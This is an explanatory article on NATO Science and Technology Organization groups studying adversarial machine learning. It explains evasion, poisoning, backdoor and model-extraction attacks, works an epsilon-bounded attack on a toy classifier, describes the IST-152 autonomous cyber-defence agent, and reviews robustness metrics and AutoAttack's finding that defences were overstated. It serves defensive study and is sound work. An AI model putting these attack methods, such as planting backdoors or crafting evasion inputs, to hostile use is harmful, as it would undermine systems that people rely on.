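# NATO Science and Technology Organization research groups on adversarial machine learning

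## How NATO organises defence research, and how machine learning is attacked

NATO allies carry out joint defence research through the Science and Technology Organization (STO). The STO does little research itself, apart from the work of its maritime laboratory in Italy. Scientists from government laboratories, armed forces, universities and companies in the member states form temporary groups that work on one subject for a few years and publish what they can. Since the late 2010s, some of these groups have worked on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them.

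A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Armed forces use, or want to use, such systems to find vehicles in drone footage, sort radar returns and spot intruders on a network. Like any software, these systems make accidental mistakes, but the groups mainly study mistakes that an opponent causes deliberately.

### The STO and its panels

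Shared research is nearly as old as the alliance. NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) traces the STO's ancestry to an aerospace advisory group that started in 1952. According to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023), the STO itself was formed by merging an older research organisation with NATO's undersea research centre, after NATO decided at its 2010 Lisbon summit to reform its agencies.

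A Science and Technology Board of senior national research officials governs the STO. Its chair, the Chief Scientist, is also the senior science adviser to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's top political body. The board answers to the Council through two committees, one of military chiefs and one of national armaments directors. Three offices do the daily work: the Chief Scientist's staff in Brussels, the maritime centre in La Spezia, and the Collaboration Support Office in Neuilly-sur-Seine, just outside Paris. The Collaboration Support Office runs the administration for the research groups. Nordic Defence Sector's *New chief at NATO's research organisation STO* reported that a French general, Patrick Aufort, took charge of that office on 1 July 2026, during a restructuring.

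The scientific and technical committees, most of which are called panels, sit below the board. In early 2024 there were seven, covering vehicles, human factors and medicine, information systems, operational analysis, systems integration, sensors, and modelling and simulation. The STO created an eighth that year, for what it calls technology and science incubation, and planned for it to begin work in 2025. NATO STO's *2024 Highlights* names quantum technologies as one of the new committee's two themes. NATO STO's *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air) 2026* (2026) still gives the number of committees as eight, and also reports about 460 activities and more than 5,000 scientists and engineers. Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*, a blog post written with the help of an AI assistant, puts the number of committees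 at nine. The vacancy notification is the better source, though the restructuring may well change the figure.

Most of the work on adversarial machine learning falls under the Information Systems Technology (IST) panel, which covers command and control, communications, cyber security, intelligence and surveillance, with a declared emphasis on artificial intelligence. Questions about fooling an image recogniser therefore usually go to people who also deal with network intrusions, and the early groups approached the subject from network security.

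Nations fund the research by sending experts to the groups they join and paying for their time. NATO STO (2024) calls such contributions "in-kind donations" and describes the nations as the direct funders of the shared programme. The STO's accounts therefore leave out most of what a research group costs. NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025) puts the STO's total expenses for 2024 at €45.2 million, but the maritime centre alone, which is funded by its customers, had revenue of over €36 million. NATO's common funds pay for the Brussels and Paris offices.

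Under this arrangement, a subject gets a group when enough governments want to assign people to it. In the science and technology strategy that defence ministers endorsed in June 2025, NATO (2025) acknowledges that all of this work depends on the nations' own policy and funding decisions. The existence of several groups on attacks against machine learning is some evidence that allies care about the problem, but sending two scientists to meetings is a far smaller commitment than funding procurement.

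### From proposal to report

Each panel meets in spring and autumn, and new activities start at these meetings. Ideas can come from a nation, a NATO body, a panel member or any scientist in the network. Under NATO STO's procedure, the panel asks the nations present whether they would put resources into a small preliminary study by an exploratory team.

The exploratory team on AI security, IST-ET-125, went through these early steps. An exploratory team lasts a year and needs at least two nations. Tien Pham, a member at large of the IST panel, works for MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. In *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*, Trifiletti describes how Pham helped start proposals for two teams, one on adopting AI and the other on threats to AI systems that allies use together. More than ten countries and NATO bodies backed both teams, which began work in Paris in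 March 2023.

An exploratory team investigates whether a subject justifies a full activity. If its members think it does, they write a technical activity proposal, which needs the support of at least four nations and the panel's unanimous endorsement. The proposal then goes to the board under a silence procedure, which means it is approved unless a member objects within two weeks. Scientists with a more mature idea can skip the exploratory team and write a full proposal.

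The usual result is a research task group, a team of national experts that may run for up to three years. It can hold demonstrations or field trials, but it normally ends with a technical report. Two groups on this subject were due to start in 2024: IST-215, on AI assurance and security, and IST-221, on defence against adversarial attacks on machine learning systems. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence lists IST-221 as running until 2027, so the example here of how a group finishes comes from the sensors panel. SET-322 spent three years on ways to evaluate tracking algorithms, with specialists from 12 NATO countries and two NATO agencies. It held its last meeting in Portsmouth in March 2026, according to Sopra Steria's *NATO SET 322 RTG concludes three years of collaborative research*.

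The STO's diagram of this life cycle ends with distribution of the publication and does not cover whether a ministry then uses the report. The current restructuring is partly an attempt to address that. It adds Capability Coordination Groups, which are meant to carry results to the people who develop military equipment. The STO was still hiring staff for these groups in the summer of 2026.

At symposia and specialists' meetings, people present research done elsewhere. A research symposium covers a broad subject through keynote speeches, talks and posters. A research specialists' meeting brings together a smaller group to discuss a narrower question. Both usually produce a volume of papers. Each paper gives its own authors' findings, so readers should treat the volume differently from a task group's report, which a multinational team has agreed to issue under its name.

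| Activity | Duration | Product | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory team | About one year | Advice on whether to go further, often a proposal | IST-ET-125, threats to coalition AI systems |
| Research task group | Up to three years | Technical report | IST-221, defence against adversarial attacks |
| Research symposium | One event | Published papers | IST-210, AI security and assurance |
| Research specialists' meeting | One event | Published papers | IST-241, AI vulnerabilities |

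### Four kinds of attack

Suppose an army wants a model that classifies drone images as "vehicle" or "no vehicle". Engineers collect thousands of labelled images, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels. The weights then stay fixed and the model goes into service. An opponent can interfere before or after the model goes into service.

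An evasion attack takes place after training. The attacker changes the model's input, not the model itself, so that it gives a wrong answer. The change can be digital, such as a few altered pixel values in an image file, or physical, such as a printed pattern on the roof of a truck. Such a pattern resembles camouflage, but ordinary camouflage is meant to hide the truck from any observer. An adversarial pattern exploits the model's decision rule, so it may look garish to a person and still make the software miss the truck.

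In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process. Military pictures of enemy equipment are scarce, so developers may gather others from the open internet, where an opponent can plant mislabelled ones. An attacker can also poison a model that keeps learning in service. For example, if an intrusion detector updates itself every week on recent network traffic, an intruder can raise the volume of strange traffic a little each week until the detector treats it as normal.

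A backdoor is a hidden response that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a subcontractor could deliver a ship classifier that labels any vessel with a particular deck marking as a fishing boat. The classifier would still do well in every acceptance test if none of the test images showed the marking. One common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training images, but someone with access to the finished weights can also insert one directly. Militaries worry mostly about supply chains, since few defence ministries build every model from scratch.

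Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. An opponent who captures a sealed targeting unit may be unable to read its encrypted weights but can still show it thousands of pictures, record each output and train a second model on the results. The copy is useful in itself, and the opponent can also use it to practise evasion attacks without risk of alerting anybody.

### What the attacker knows

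The difficulty of these attacks depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design, its weights and usually its defences. An enemy could get this information from a drone that comes down intact with readable memory.

Black-box attackers know nothing about a model's internals and work only from its inputs and outputs. Someone trying to get a malicious attachment past a military mail filter, for example, can send variants and see which ones arrive. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, which may be the most realistic case for armed forces. If an army adapts a free, public image detector to recognise armoured vehicles, an opponent can download the same detector and will lack only the army's own pictures and the final adjustments.

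Keeping a model secret protects it less than one might expect, because an input that fools one model will often fool another that learned a similar task from similar data. An attacker can therefore build a substitute model, develop a white-box attack against it and use the same inputs on the original. A defence that relies on secrecy may also fail if a device containing the model is lost. For these reasons, researchers commonly test under white-box conditions even when they doubt that an enemy will ever have such access.

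### Putting a limit on the change

For evasion there is a standard definition. Take a clean input C that the model classifies correctly. An altered input A is an adversarial example if the model gets A wrong and the difference between the two stays within a limit, written ε (epsilon):

f(C) = y,  f(A) ≠ y,  and ‖A − C‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model and y is the correct answer. The double bars denote a norm, which expresses the size of all the changes as a single number. The definition would be useless without the limit, because an attacker could replace a picture of a tank with a picture of a field, and the model would be right to change its answer. A small ε stands in for the assumption that the correct answer has stayed the same.

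Three norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, so it suits faint changes spread across an entire image. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm counts how many inputs changed, regardless of by how much, so it suits a sticker that completely covers a few pixels. L0 isn't strictly a norm, but it is usually treated as one.

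### A worked example

A linear classifier is simple enough to attack by hand. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, whose sign determines the class. The classifier in this example has four inputs, brightness readings between 0 and 1, with weights 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. A positive score means "vehicle".

The attacker may change each reading by at most 0.2, so ε is 0.2 under the L∞ norm. To reduce the score the most, the attacker lowers readings with positive weights and raises those with negative weights.

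| Weight | Clean reading | Altered reading | Clean product | Altered product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| **Score** | | | **0.30** | **−0.10** |

The score falls by 0.4, so the model no longer detects the vehicle. The drop equals ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.2 × 2.0. Since the clean score is 0.3, any ε above 0.15 is enough to prevent detection.

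Random interference of the same strength would rarely change the answer. If each reading moves up or down by 0.2 at random, only one of the 16 possible combinations changes it. A model can therefore do well in tests with noisy images and still be easily fooled by somebody who knows its weights.

The choice of norm matters just as much. Under L2 with ε again at 0.2, the most the attacker can take off the score is 0.2, and the classifier holds. Under L0 with permission to change a single reading, the attacker sets the first one to zero, the score drops to −0.05 and the classifier fails. A claim that a model is "robust at 0.2" means nothing until one knows which norm its author used. (Measures of robustness build on this definition, and task group IST-169 surveyed them in 2021.)

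Real images have far more than four inputs, which gives the attacker a greater advantage. If the weights have an average size m and there are n inputs, the attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n, which grows in proportion to n. Random changes partly cancel one another, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. If the weights are equal in size, the attacker's largest possible shift is twice the typical random shift with four inputs, and about 388 times with the 150,528 inputs of a 224 × 224 pixel colour image. Changes too small for a person to notice can therefore add up to a large shift if they all move the score in the same direction.

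A bigger image can also contain more evidence for the right answer, so the clean score may grow too. The attacker gains when that score grows more slowly than the number of inputs, as tends to happen with ordinary image classifiers.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and applied it to neural networks. Near any given input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model, with its gradient (how fast the error changes as each input changes) in place of the weights. Their method computes the gradient once and moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the error. Later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, because the linear approximation is only accurate near the point where the gradient was computed.

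For military use, the weak point of this approach is ε. A pattern on a truck roof changes some pixels a lot, and it has to keep working as the light and the drone's height and angle change, none of which the norm measures. ε suits malicious software even less. Changing one byte can stop a program from running, while adding a million bytes that never execute may leave its behaviour unchanged, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the attack still works.

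## The first groups, 2016 to 2022: machine learning in cyber defence

The STO's work on attacks against machine learning grew out of its research on malicious software. In the late 2010s its cyber defence researchers wanted programs that could learn to protect military computers, and they assumed that an enemy would already have broken into some of those computers. A defending program would then share a computer with an opponent that had good reason to deceive it. Two task groups worked on such programs. IST-152 designed an autonomous agent, and IST-163 studied deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

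### IST-152 and its agent

IST-152 began in September 2016. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019) lists four of its publications, all on open websites. One of them, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), covers a workshop the group held in 2017. Its 21 authors include some from companies such as Leidos and others from military laboratories.

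The group's main product was a reference architecture, a common plan of parts and connections that different countries could follow so that their agents would work together. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Kott, Pihelgas and Panico, 2018) summarizes it. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018, revised September 2019) presents it in full.

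The design covers a single vehicle, ship or drone with one or more computers aboard, at least one of which is known or suspected to contain malware. Ordinarily, sensors send data to a central site where analysts look for intruders. In battle, jamming or radio silence may cut that link, and a vehicle's crew lacks the time and training to do the analysts' job. Software on the vehicle therefore has to find the malware and destroy or weaken it, mostly without human help. Kott and colleagues distinguish this software from the programs that found and repaired flaws in friendly software in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

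### How the agent works

The agent begins by sensing. It collects system logs, network traffic, and data about files and its own memory and functions. It puts this into a common format, merges related records and removes duplicates.

Next it compares the new data with a stored description of how the vehicle's systems normally behave, labels programs and files as friendly or hostile, and records signs of a break-in. It also checks whether it is running inside a virtual machine or a debugger, which would suggest that someone is reverse-engineering it. An opponent who succeeded could then mount white-box attacks.

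Planning uses two functions. The first, f_a, takes the current state of the world and returns the actions that are feasible in it. The second, f_w, takes a state and an action and returns the states that might follow, possibly with probabilities:

f_a(state) → {feasible actions}

f_w(state, action) → {possible next states}

In the report's example, a vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed unexpectedly and the agent has detected an unfamiliar radio transmission. f_a might offer three options: do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the entire computer system. For the second option, f_w might predict that a weapon will malfunction. The agent then applies both functions to each predicted state, building a tree of possible futures. With ten feasible actions at each step and three possible results for each action, a three-step plan has 27,000 possible paths and a six-step plan has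 729 million. The report acknowledges that a real agent would have to prune the tree, and suggests that a trained neural network could replace the search altogether.

Action selection then compares the plans with the agent's goals, such as protecting the vehicle's data, keeping the crew safe and completing the mission. If the situation is urgent, it chooses one of the first plans proposed; otherwise it waits for more.

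The part that carries out the plan has administrator privileges. It can restore or delete files, scan for viruses, move services to different network ports and plant fake password files to slow an intruder. It also monitors the results and adjusts the plan if something goes wrong. Where conditions allow, agents exchange information and agree on joint plans. A learning component is supposed to improve all these functions with experience.

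One chapter follows an imaginary attack on a vehicle through the first two stages.

| Event | What the sensors detect | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Malware enters the vehicle management system during maintenance | Nothing | No change |
| It tries to reach the battle management system | A connection between the two systems | Both are behaving abnormally |
| It takes over the battle management system | A breach of that system's integrity | That system is more likely to be compromised |
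| It tries to reach the communication system | A connection from the vehicle management system | Both are behaving abnormally |
| It takes over the communication system | Nothing | No change |
| The vehicle management system malfunctions | Abnormal vehicle responses | That system is very probably compromised |

The agent misses both the original infection and the loss of the radios. In another chapter's story of a similar attack, the agents warn one another, the communication system refuses unauthorised changes, and the maintenance team finds the malware before the vehicle leaves its camp. Both stories are illustrations and don't show how well a real agent would perform.

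### An enemy who deceives the agent

Kott and colleagues require the agent to be "resistant to compromise" and to work on a machine where hostile software is already active. Much of the protection they propose is concealment, because malware that has information about the agent will try to find and destroy it. To read a sensor, the agent usually has to send the operating system a request that malware may intercept. Kott and colleagues therefore recommend reading sensors only on demand when the agent needs to stay hidden, but concede that this could cut the agent off from outside orders.

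They also expect the enemy to feed the agent false data. All incoming data, including messages from friendly agents and headquarters, pass through the cleaning step described above. That should catch obviously bad data, but it is a weaker defence against false data that looks plausible. If malware carries out an evasion attack by keeping its traffic within the range the agent treats as normal, the cleaning step has nothing to remove. Cross-checking sources would help, though an intruder with full control of a machine may be able to falsify both its logs and its network records.

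The chapter on collaboration, by Edlira Dushku and Luigi Mancini, covers how agents can guard against impostors and compromised agents. Agents must authenticate one another with encryption keys they received in advance. The scheme also has to withstand a Sybil attack, in which one opponent pretends to be many participants to sway a joint decision. Keys give less protection if an enemy takes over a genuine agent, because that agent already holds valid ones. In one scenario, an agent that detects a compromised component opens a hidden channel to the others and tells them to distrust data from the affected vehicle, but this works only if some agent detects the compromise.

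A deceived agent could do harm as well as miss an attack. The paper acknowledges that the agent's actions might disable friendly software or destroy important data, and argues that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. Rules of engagement limit what the agent may delete, and it may act destructively only on its own computer. Even so, an opponent might only need to imitate the symptoms of a severe break-in during combat, when the agent chooses quickly and one of its options is to shut the computers down.

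Learning makes deception harder to contain, because a false record can also affect later decisions. The report's chapter on learning gives example methods, including reusing past cases and training a neural network to estimate the reward for the next action. These methods depend on the agent's record of its own experience. Some of that experience will come from machines under enemy control, which gives the enemy a chance to poison the training data.

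Parts of the design reduce this danger. Most army systems have precisely defined operating limits, so engineers can set the baseline of normal behaviour in advance. An intruder can't shift a fixed baseline by slowly increasing strange traffic. The group also wants developers to compute f_a and f_w beforehand and update them when the vehicle goes in for overhaul. But an agent with a learning component could update them continuously, which would bring the problem back. Overhauls are also risky, since the malware arrives during maintenance in both of the group's imagined attacks.

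In the report's overview chapter, Paul Théron lists "stealth and security" among the agent's functions but notes that this release does not describe how the agent monitors and manages its own security. A separate appendix does discuss security and trust. The agent is also required to send a controller, on request, data for judging whether to trust it, but the link for sending those data will often be down on the battlefield the report describes.

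IST-152 recognised early that an enemy might try to fool its agent, but it mostly addressed this by writing requirements. In 2019 its members knew of no existing agent with the capabilities they described, so nobody could measure how easily an enemy would fool one. They hoped the architecture would be a starting point for purchases by NATO countries, and *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* lists preparing an industry working group as a further task for the group. A later book chapter, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), credits the NATO project with the idea, develops the design further and discusses risk and trust. The 2019 design predates agents built on large language models, and the STO has since planned a new group on AI agents for cyber security.

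### IST-163 and deep learning

IST-163 studied deep learning across cyber defence, a broader subject than IST-152's design of one kind of defender. The group ran from 2018 to 2022 and included specialists in data science, machine learning, cyber defence, simulation and systems engineering. According to NATO STO's *STO-TR-IST-163 Deep Machine Learning for Cyber Defense*, a public summary of its technical report, the group wanted to pool what NATO countries knew, find the gaps between civilian solutions and military needs, and move the most promising civilian methods into military use.

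The vehicles in IST-152's report show why such gaps might exist. Their components exchange data over specialised links such as MIL-STD-1553, a military standard for connecting equipment. A commercial intrusion detector trained on office traffic would have little basis for recognising normal behaviour on those links.

IST-163 compared current cyber defence practice with guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose computer security advice is widely used. It also assessed the limitations and difficulties. NATO STO does not name the guidelines or give the results of the comparison in the summary.

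The group also discussed how allies could share methods and models, and reviewed the state of the art in sharing data. The summary contains no finding on which approach works best. Sharing data is risky because records of an intrusion can reveal where a country's networks are weak. Sharing a trained model avoids handing over the raw records, but a recipient who cannot inspect the training data finds it harder to rule out a backdoor.

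The summary does not mention attacks on the learning systems themselves. The technical report covers "open challenges", which may well include such attacks, but the public description has too little detail to count IST-163 as a group on adversarial machine learning. The group is better evidence that by 2018 allied governments thought deep learning useful enough for cyber defence to study it together.

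### The Chief Scientist's review of 2022

In August 2022 the Chief Scientist's office published an overview of the STO's AI research from 2010 to 2021. Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, sorted the work into seven areas: advanced algorithms; command, control, communications and computers; human-machine cooperation; intelligence and surveillance; maintenance and logistics; training and simulation; and unmanned vehicles. A considerable share of the research applied AI to intelligence and surveillance.

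None of the seven areas is the security or assurance of AI, and the main findings in the executive summary do not mention attacks on AI systems. The chapters on algorithms and on command and control, where the IST panel ran most of the work, summarise 11 completed activities, none of which was mainly about attacks on machine learning. The two chapters also list 15 challenges for future research, of which three concern robustness, manipulated inputs or verification. One of the three is the need for training, testing and validation methods that make learning tools resilient to input manipulation.

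These counts are a rough guide. Granak and colleagues warn that national teams used AI terms inconsistently, so a group could worry about deception without using the word "adversarial", as several did. A 2018 meeting on big data and military decisions, IST-160, noted that outsiders could inject false data and so affect the confidence that AI tools report. It also concluded that code had become too large and complex for formal analysis, which made adaptive AI hard to verify. A later workshop, IST-178, stressed the need to identify corrupted data, particularly when training neural networks. Its participants considered accepting data only from known sources but thought this might be too restrictive.

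The review was meant to help NATO adopt AI, but its command and control chapter concludes that there was no way at the time to verify AI output. This suggests that by 2022 the STO had identified the assurance problem but had not yet given it much dedicated research.

IST-144 had little to do with cyber defence, but it has the clearest link to the later work. From 2016 to 2020, it worked on software for searching and analysing video, images, speech and text. It concluded that armed forces could trust systems based on machine learning only if they could prove that the systems were robust and accountable, meaning that decision-makers could document why a system recommended an action. Granak and colleagues give this conclusion as the rationale for IST-169, the task group that later surveyed ways of measuring robustness.

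## Measuring robustness: the 2021 survey by task group IST-169

The early cyber defence groups treated deception of a learning system as one hazard among many, whereas task group IST-169 focused entirely on the weaknesses of machine learning. NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work and Budget for Year 2021* lists it as "Robustness and Accountability in Machine Learning Systems" among the activities continuing that year, without a start or end date. The usual three-year limit does not reliably indicate when it finished, because the same list still includes IST-152, which began in 2016. It is also unclear whether the group issued a final technical report. The STO puts its unclassified publications on its website, according to NATO STO's *2022 CPoW Report*, but a report could have a restricted readership.

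*Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* (2021), by de Marchi, Sharp and colleagues, is the main public account of the group's thinking. Its ten authors, from eight countries, presented it at IST-190, a symposium on AI in hybrid military operations, and won the best paper award.

One of the group's examples is a missile detector that somebody has trained to ignore a single type of missile. The customer can't find this backdoor by examining the model, because the model is too large and complex. The group planned to study how such training works, how developers can avoid it, and what documentation a customer should demand. It also worried about sensors that feed data straight into fast automated decisions, because an opponent who can predict what the sensors will collect can prepare fakes.

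For accountability, the other half of the group's title, de Marchi and colleagues wanted records that would let someone verify later that a decision was right given the information available at the time. They complained that existing systems offered only "take it or leave it" output.

### Robustness in the face of what?

De Marchi and colleagues took their definition of robustness from a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms. The published standard defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No test can cover every circumstance, so the researchers asked "robustness in the face of what?" For example, a sonar classifier might cope with storms and unfamiliar merchant ships but fail when a submarine plays recorded whale song.

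They divided up the circumstances using four sets of inputs from Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a review of how to gather evidence that a learned model is safe enough for its intended use. Ashmore worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

The largest set contains every input the model can accept. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with 256 levels per colour, the number of possible inputs has more than 362,000 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. The other three sets lie inside this one:

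- The operational set contains the inputs a model should expect in its intended use, such as drone images of roads and fields in daylight.
- The failure set contains the inputs that arrive when another part of the system breaks, such as pictures from a cracked lens or a radio link that drops half of each frame.
- The adversarial set contains the inputs an attacker may supply.

*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2025) mentions two cases involving Tesla cars that illustrate the difference. In one, the software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. That image belongs to the operational set because the moon may appear in any car's camera at night. In the other, researchers misled Autopilot with stickers on the road, which belong to the adversarial set.

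These sets overlap. An opponent can wait for fog before moving, and jamming can produce the same broken pictures as a faulty radio. For a tester, the important difference is who chooses the input. In ordinary use, inputs arrive with fairly stable frequencies, so a tester can estimate an error rate from a sample. If the model fails on one image in 10,000, that rate is 0.01%. An opponent who finds that image can present it every time, raising the rate to 100%.

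Ashmore and colleagues treat full coverage of the adversarial set as an open challenge. Developers can take more photographs of roads, including through broken lenses, but the adversarial set depends on the opponent's ingenuity and on the model itself. Retraining a model changes which inputs fool it, so attack images made for last year's version may miss weaknesses in this year's.

### Increasing a disturbance until the model fails

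The survey describes a method that works for any of these sets. A tester picks a measurable disturbance, decides what performance the mission requires, and increases the disturbance until the model no longer meets that requirement. Suppose a vehicle detector must be right at least 90% of the time. It scores 96% on clean images, 93% when random noise changes each pixel by up to 10 levels, and 88% at 20 levels. Its breaking point for this noise is between 10 and 20 levels.

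With this method, the tester doesn't need to know why the model fails and can use the same procedure for fog, missing pixels or the share of poisoned examples in the training data. The result is also easy to compare with field conditions if someone has measured how much fog or noise to expect there.

But each result covers only one disturbance. A detector that tolerates moderate fog and moderate noise separately may fail when they occur together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Like the four-input classifier worked through earlier, a model can also pass a test with random noise and still be easy to fool with a disturbance chosen by an attacker.

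### Accuracy, frequency and severity

For evasion attacks, the simplest measure in the survey is accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has changed them by at most ε. If a model classifies 95 of 100 clean images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 40 of those, its accuracy under attack is 55%.

Two other measures come from *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016). Both are based on ρ(x), the distance from an input x to the nearest input that the model labels differently. The paper measures this distance with the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. If ρ(x) is small, a small change to x is enough to change the label.

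Adversarial frequency is the probability that this distance is within the limit:

φ(ε) = P[ρ(x) ≤ ε]

Adversarial severity is the average distance among only those inputs that an attacker can defeat within the limit:

μ(ε) = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε]

On the second measure, a smaller number means greater severity. If the average distance is one pixel level, the attacker hardly needs to change anything.

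Neither measure accounts for whether the original answer was right. A model that labels every picture "vehicle" never changes its answer, so its adversarial frequency is zero and it looks perfectly robust. Accuracy under attack reveals this flaw because it counts only correct answers. A buyer would want to see it alongside accuracy on clean inputs.

### Ten images and two models

Suppose two models classify the same ten images correctly, and the perturbation limit ε is 8 pixel levels on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker can fool model A on six images, each at distance 7, and model B on two, each at distance 1. Fooling either model on any of its remaining images requires a distance greater than ε.

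| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack at ε = 8 | 40% | 80% |
| Adversarial frequency | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial severity (average distance) | 7 | 1 |

Model B does better on accuracy and frequency, and model A on severity. The better choice depends on how much the attacker can change:

| Largest change the attacker can make | Model A: images still correct | Model B: images still correct |
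|---|---|---|
| 0 levels | 10 | 10 |
| 1 to 6 levels | 10 | 8 |
| 7 or 8 levels | 4 | 8 |

An intruder who alters images on their way to headquarters might change pixels by less than 4 levels so that an analyst doesn't notice. Model A makes no mistakes against this intruder. If the intruder doesn't need to hide the changes and can use all 8 levels, model B is much safer. An opponent who paints a truck roof can change some pixels by 100 levels or more, so this test gives little reason to choose either model against that opponent.

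Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important measure in most cases and use severity to separate models with similar frequencies. This order makes sense because severity can get worse when a model improves. Suppose a third model is fooled on three images, at distances 1, 7 and 7, which gives an average of 5. Its developers then strengthen it so that the two images at distance 7 are safe within the limit. The average falls to 1, which is a worse severity, even though the model is fooled less often and no image has become easier to attack.

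One way around this is to drop the limit and average the distance over all inputs. The survey by de Marchi and colleagues defines severity this way, as does a paper it cites, *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020). But the result then depends on images that the attacker may never be able to exploit. If all the remaining images in the example lie at distance 9, model A averages 7.8 and model B 7.4, so A looks better. At distance 20, the averages are 12.2 and 16.2, so B looks better. "Severity" in two reports can therefore refer to different calculations that rank the same models in opposite orders.

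### An error in the severity passage

The survey also repeats a passage in which Bastani and colleagues explain how frequency and severity can diverge. In the original, a network has high frequency but low severity when most of its adversarial examples are "about ε distance away" from the starting image, where ε is the largest distance the test allows. Model A fits this description because the attacker often succeeds but needs changes of 7 levels out of a permitted 8.

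De Marchi and colleagues inserted the words "[a very small]" into this passage, which reverses its meaning. Low severity would then mean that tiny changes fool the model, which is high severity in the original. In the example, the altered passage would attribute model B's weakness to model A. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats the passage with its original meaning, using δ for the limit.

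The slip is understandable, because mathematicians often use ε for a very small quantity and the survey's definition of severity leaves out the limit that gives the symbol its meaning here. The wording in the original is also confusing, since "low severity" corresponds to a high number. The mistake doesn't affect the formulas, but anyone who copies the survey's explanation into a test requirement could prefer the wrong model.

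### A score is only as good as the attack

All these measures assume that the tester can find the adversarial examples that exist. For a large neural network, an exhaustive search for the nearest one is impossible. Bastani and colleagues made the search manageable by looking only in the region around an input where the network behaves exactly like a linear model. The nearest example in that region may not be the nearest overall, so the true distance can be shorter than the measured one.

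They also found that the choice of search method could make a defence look better than it was. They used an older attack to generate adversarial examples for a network that reads handwritten digits, then trained the network further on those examples. The network appeared more robust when they tested it with the same attack, but not when they tested it with their own method. It had learned to resist the older attack but was still vulnerable to adversarial examples found in other ways.

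De Marchi and colleagues draw a similar warning from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Most developers at the time tested their defences with projected gradient descent, a many-step gradient attack that pulls the image back whenever a step takes it past the limit. Croce and Hein identified two common reasons this attack misses adversarial examples.

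First, the usual version takes steps of a fixed size. Large steps help early exploration and small ones help settle on the best point nearby, so any fixed size is a compromise. Croce and Hein's version starts with large steps, halves their size when progress stalls, and restarts from the best point found so far.

Second, an attack that follows a gradient can fail against a very confident model. When the model's confidence in its answer is close to 100%, the computer can round the gradient of the usual error measure to zero. The attack then has no direction to move in, and the model appears robust. Croce and Hein showed this with a published model by dividing its output scores by a constant, which allowed the attack to work without changing any of the model's decisions. They also designed an error measure that such scaling does not affect.

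Their test, AutoAttack, combines two improved gradient attacks, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change to an image, and a random-search attack that needs only the model's outputs. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with non-random defences and measured lower accuracy than the developers had claimed for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of them.

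Most claims in the study were somewhat too high, and a minority were badly wrong. One model for recognising objects in small colour photographs had a claimed accuracy of 31.4% under attack, which AutoAttack reduced to zero. One of the four attacks would have been badly misleading on its own, because it left this model with an accuracy of 89.48%. Another model, for handwritten digits, fell from a claimed 64.25% to zero. By contrast, a well-known model trained on adversarial examples lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

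An attack can give only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might succeed where it failed, but a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. For one of the digit models, a proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 93.32% within the limit, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between those figures. Few models have such a useful guarantee. Croce and Hein noted that, for colour photographs with larger permitted changes, provable defences could not yet compete with training on adversarial examples.

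A defence ministry therefore cannot easily interpret a supplier's robustness figure without knowing which attack was used and with what settings. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack also keeps the usual limits on pixel changes, so a good result gives little assurance about painted trucks or altered malware.

### Measurement since the survey

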